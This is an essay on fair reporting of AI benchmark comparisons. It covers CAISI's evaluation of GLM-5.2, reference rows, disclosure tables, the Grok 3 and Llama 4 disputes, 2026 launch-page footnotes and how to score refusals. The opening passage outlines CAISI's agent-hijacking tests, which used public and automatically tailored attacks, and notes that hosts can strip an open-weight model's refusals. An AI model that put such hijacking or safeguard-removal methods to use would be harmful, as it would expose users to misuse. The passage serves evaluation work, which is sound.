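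CAISI described its methods more fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. To measure capability, it tested American models with their system-level safeguards (those outside the model) switched off. To measure safety, it switched them on, as they are for the public. The models kept their trained tendency to refuse, so the capability tests did not remove every safeguard. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers throughout and warned that Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

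The hijacking tests avoided the bias of testing one model with attacks chosen because they worked on another. For each model, CAISI used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on a separate set. It also used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. CAISI's earlier hijacking experiments used only agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could not have been used to rank models.

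None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. With only ten tasks, that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26 per cent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI points out that the safeguard results measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts, since anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse.

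Politics is one reason to be cautious about these comparisons. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements could still be accurate, but outsiders can't repeat all of them because several of the benchmarks are private.

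The choice of tests also affects the comparison. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is useful, but a test of only one government's narratives has the same flaw as a set of prompts developed against one model. To compare political bias fairly, evaluators would need to include misleading claims from other governments, including the American one.

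CAISI could settle the question about filters more easily by running GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API as well as on its own servers. The difference in results would show how much Z.ai's service adds to the model's own safeguards. Users could then compare that service with the American products, and people worried about misuse of the downloaded model could use the results from CAISI's servers.

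## How to report models that are not matched

Researchers cannot retrain a closed commercial model to match their own small model, but they may still have good reason to report its score. For example, it can show readers whether much better results are possible. *RECIPE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the remaining steps of practical tasks, such as repairing a bicycle. On four datasets it averaged 46.6 per cent, up from 39.2 for its backbone. The paper also tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, whose scores of 56.3 and 55.5 show that there was still room for improvement.

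Leaving out an unmatched model can also hide a weak result. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to detect anxiety in social media posts. The model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but well below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). With only Luna in the table, the small model would have appeared to beat large commercial models in general. The paper recommends that anyone who compares a model with only one company's products say so.

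### What makes a reference row

Authors should keep a reference row out of the ranking and draw no conclusion about causes from it. They should also list how its model differs from the ranked ones.

*RECIPE* comes close to this. It reports the two commercial models it tests in a separate appendix table captioned "not a fair comparison". It estimates that they are about a hundred times larger than its own model and notes that outsiders don't know their training data. All the models received the same kind of text description of the earlier steps, so at least the inputs matched.

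The label "upper-envelope reference" is a weak point because it suggests that the commercial scores are a ceiling. On one dataset, COIN, the 7-billion-parameter model beat both commercial models, scoring 46.7 per cent against their 44.8 and 43.5. OpenAI and Google also had stronger models than these two, which might themselves have scored higher with the video than with a text description of it.

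Companies can change a closed model after the test, so its row needs the test date. For this reason, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls its results for commercially hosted models illustrative. It gives the test date (8 May 2026) and publishes the prompt, the models' exact API names and the time of each call.

Avoiding claims about cause is harder, because a plausible explanation is often available. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which introduces a family of Romanian language models, found that the larger of two models had more "collapsed" embeddings, meaning its numerical representations of different texts were crowded together. But the smaller model had trained on far more data relative to its size. The paper reports this confound and does not conclude that larger models generally have the problem.

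### Grouping rows, or leaving them out

Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, tested a robot controller that writes its movements as ordinary numbers, with no change to the backbone's design. They divided the models in their LIBERO table by whether developers had pretrained them on large collections of robot data, which VLA-0 had not had. These are some of the average success rates:

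| Model | Without robot pretraining | With robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | – |
| π0.5-KI | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| π0-FAST | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| π0 | – | 94.2% |
| GR00T-N1 | – | 93.9% |

Goyal and colleagues base their main comparison on the models without robot pretraining and include the others "for completeness". This controls for robot pretraining but not for the backbone, which the table doesn't list for most models. They also repeat VLA-0's score among the pretrained models and rank it against them, so those models are not really included just for reference.

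*Multiscale Aggregated Hierarchical Attention (MAHA)* (Erden, 2025) is stricter. Erden trained a new, more efficient form of attention and five existing ones in the same 12-layer network, with the same data and settings. One table lists the data, text length, model size and protocol behind each set of results, and whether the results are directly comparable. The main results are comparable within each column. Erden marks a pair of training curves from random text as illustrative only, and omits the published scores of newer methods such as Mamba because including them would confuse differences in scale and protocol with differences in architecture.

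The drawback is that readers can't tell how MAHA compares with recent methods. None of the baselines is newer than 2020, and each result comes from a single run. Reference rows for the accuracy tests would have given them some idea of how it compares. Training one recent method in the same network would be better, and Erden names this as a priority for future work.

Planning ahead can reduce the number of unmatched rows. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as its main backbone because the two closest rival systems were built on it, then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B.

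A paper can also report matched and unmatched results together. *Tevatron Meets Megatron* (2026) compared two software systems for training search models. The new system finished 22 per cent sooner when each system used its recommended settings, but only about 4 per cent sooner when the settings were matched. The first figure is useful to readers who will use the recommended settings, and the second shows that most of the gain comes from those settings.

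### A disclosure table

Authors can list the differences in a small table, with a column for which model each one favours. Here is an invented example for two robot controllers:

| | New model | Reference model | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91% | 88% | |
| Version tested | Public weights | Public weights | Neither |
| Backbone | Open model from 2026 | Open model from 2024 | New model, probably |
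| Parameters | 4.4 billion | 7.5 billion | Reference model, probably |
| Robot training data | 2,000 demonstrations of the test tasks | The same, plus 900,000 other episodes | Reference model, probably |
| Compute, with backbone | 1.3 × 10²³ operations | 9.0 × 10²² operations | New model |
| Inputs | Two cameras | One camera | New model |
| Protocol | New observation every 10 movements | Not reported | Unknown |
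| Who ran the test | New model's developers | Reference model's developers | Unknown |
| How the result was selected | Average of three training runs | Best of five checkpoints | Reference model |

The last column is the most useful because authors have to think about the direction of each difference to fill it in. The new model is smaller but used more training compute, since its backbone was trained on more tokens. It also had a second camera. The authors can report that their system scored 3 points higher, but they can't attribute the lead to their method. Retraining the new model with one camera would remove one of the differences with little extra work.

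### Winning at a disadvantage

An unmatched result can sometimes support a claim about a method. Suppose that a new model wins although its rival had more data, more compute and more attempts. Those advantages can't explain the win, so the new method may be even better than the scores suggest:

observed lead = effect of the method + known differences + unknown differences

If none of the known differences in backbone, training data or scale favours the new model, and there are no unknown differences, the method's effect is at least as large as the observed lead. If there are unknown differences and the lead is 3 points, they would have to favour the new model by at least 3 points in total for the method to have no benefit.

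VLA-0's win over most of the pretrained models is an argument of this kind, and it depends on robot pretraining being an advantage. Pretraining does seem to help on LIBERO, where the three models that Goyal and colleagues list both with and without it scored 1.0, 5.2 and 14.2 points higher with it. But *StarVLA-α* found that pretraining sometimes lowered scores on other benchmarks.

Unknown differences are a bigger problem for VLA-0. Its leads over the pretrained π0.5-KI and π0 are 0.4 and 0.5 points, and with 2,000 trials per model the standard error of such a difference is about 0.7. VLA-0 also averages several predictions for each movement, which added 2 points. Goyal and colleagues say that OpenVLA-OFT also does this, but they don't say whether the π models do. Without averaging, VLA-0 would score about 92.7 per cent, which is less than π0.5-KI scores without pretraining. The results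 are good evidence that a very simple design can be competitive, but not that it is better.

The effect of model size is also easy to misjudge. *RoboSeed* (2026) trained one robot controller design on six backbones, with the same number of updates for each. On RoboTwin, the version with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 backbone succeeded in 83.8 per cent of trials and the 4-billion version in 85.5 per cent. A developer who beat the larger version with a 4-billion model would therefore have little basis for claiming that the smaller size was a disadvantage.

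Training on the test task can outweigh a disadvantage in size. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to ask users for clarification when a request is unclear. The model beat an 8-billion model in nine of ten settings and a 14-billion model in seven, but neither larger model had any training for these tasks. The result shows how much task training can add, but not whether CLEAT's training method is better than others, which the paper tests separately within each model size. *RECIPE*'s lead on COIN has the same weakness, because COIN was among its training datasets.

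The argument is safest when one team tests both models under the same conditions, except for a handicap that clearly hurts one of them. OpenAI published a comparison like this, which became part of a dispute over a rival's chart.

### The Grok 3 and Llama 4 disputes

xAI's launch page *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3 per cent on AIME 2025. The score was for cons@64, in which the model answers each problem 64 times and its most common answer counts. Voting this way can raise a score a great deal. If a model gets a problem right on 40 per cent of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote among 64 attempts almost always gives the right answer.

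xAI stated in the text that it had used cons@64. The trouble was the chart, which showed two versions of Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025) reports that it left out o3-mini-high's own cons@64 score. With one attempt per problem, both versions of Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high, according to Tech Edition (2025).

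xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had presented results in the same way. But in OpenAI's chart, the extra attempts went to the losing model. As Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* explains, OpenAI was showing that o3-mini (high) with one attempt did better than o1 (medium) with 64. That is a sound argument from disadvantage. In xAI's chart the extra attempts went to the winner, so they could explain the win. Printing both scores for every model would have avoided the dispute.

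When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported an LMArena score for a different version from the one people could download. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the announcement, which praised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is a rating calculated from wins and losses.

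LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Llama 4 was customised to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its policies. It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

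Meta did use the word "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not tell readers the fact they most needed, which was that the result came from a different model than the one they could download. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

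### Footnotes in 2026 announcements

Developers now disclose much more. In August 2026, xAI published a table of ten benchmarks for Grok 4.6 and explained in a footnote that each rival's score was the best published by its developer or anyone else. In the blog post *The table was honest*, Onyx Digital Intelligence counted seven benchmarks on which a rival had the best score. Using the rivals' best results works against Grok, so its three wins are more convincing, at least in this respect.

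The launch page OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has more than a dozen footnotes. They cover several items in the disclosure table:

| Benchmark | What OpenAI disclosed | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness (another word for scaffold), with two settings changed | Favours Astra |
| FrontierCode | Astra received an extra instruction about writing clean code | Favours Astra |
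| BenchCAD | Claude's scores come from a version of the test with three modifications | Unknown |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader | Unknown |
| All benchmarks | Scores are the highest at any level of reasoning effort | Raises scores, most of all for models tested at several levels |

OpenAI also reported results where Astra scored below another model. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, for example, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra was also slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode, even with the extra instruction.

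The ARC-AGI-3 footnote matters most. OpenAI's opening paragraphs give Astra's score as 99.9 per cent, and the table shows 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness. The footnote doesn't give this score or name the two settings. Astra is far ahead with either score, but if the other models used the standard harness, its lead over Opus 5 under equal conditions is 32.5 points, less than half the 69.7-point lead in the table.

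Some scores changed after publication. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath's hardest level fell from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then rose to 83, and a later version of the page has 87.8 again. The scores suggest that the test has about 41 problems, so the fall is about four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the corrections were meant to give its best estimates. A rerun could explain a difference of four problems, but readers had no way to check. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, proposed that companies report what has changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

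Safeguards create a newer problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators have at least three ways to score such cases. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, and that a fallback model would get 10 of the other 20 right:

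| Treatment of refused questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% |
| Use the fallback model's answers | 70% |
| Leave them out | 75% |

All three rules have counterparts in recent work. The software company Vellum notes that Fable 5 scored zero on AutomationBench wherever its safeguards intervened. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 where Fable 5.1 had refused. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* dropped every question on which any of its four models produced an error, which left 1,350 of 3,000. Counting refusals as wrong suits a user who would get no answer, and using a second model's answers suits a user whose refused requests would go to that model. Leaving refusals out comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but it favours a model that refuses the hardest questions.

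### Readers who rank the rows anyway

A common objection to reference rows is that readers will rank them whatever the caption says. There is little direct evidence on this, but press coverage supports it somewhat. The Next Web (2026) reported Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 next to its predecessor's 7.8, in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that Grok 3's reasoning models used "a large but unspecified amount of computation", but still reported that they outperformed o3-mini.

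Disclosing the details makes correction possible because specialists read them, even if most readers never see the footnote. OpenAI employees quickly noticed what was missing from xAI's chart, and The New Stack printed Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores side by side within a day or so of the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

It is better to print unmatched results than to omit them. Omitting them would make it easier for authors to hide an unfavourable comparison, and readers could still find the scores elsewhere and rank the models without any warning. The main difference should appear next to the score, so that someone who copies the number is likely to copy the difference too. A row labelled "ARC-AGI-3, standard harness: 62.7%" above one labelled "ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's harness: 99.9%" is much harder to misread than a single score with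 a footnote. These results should also have their own table, with no bold type and no ranks.
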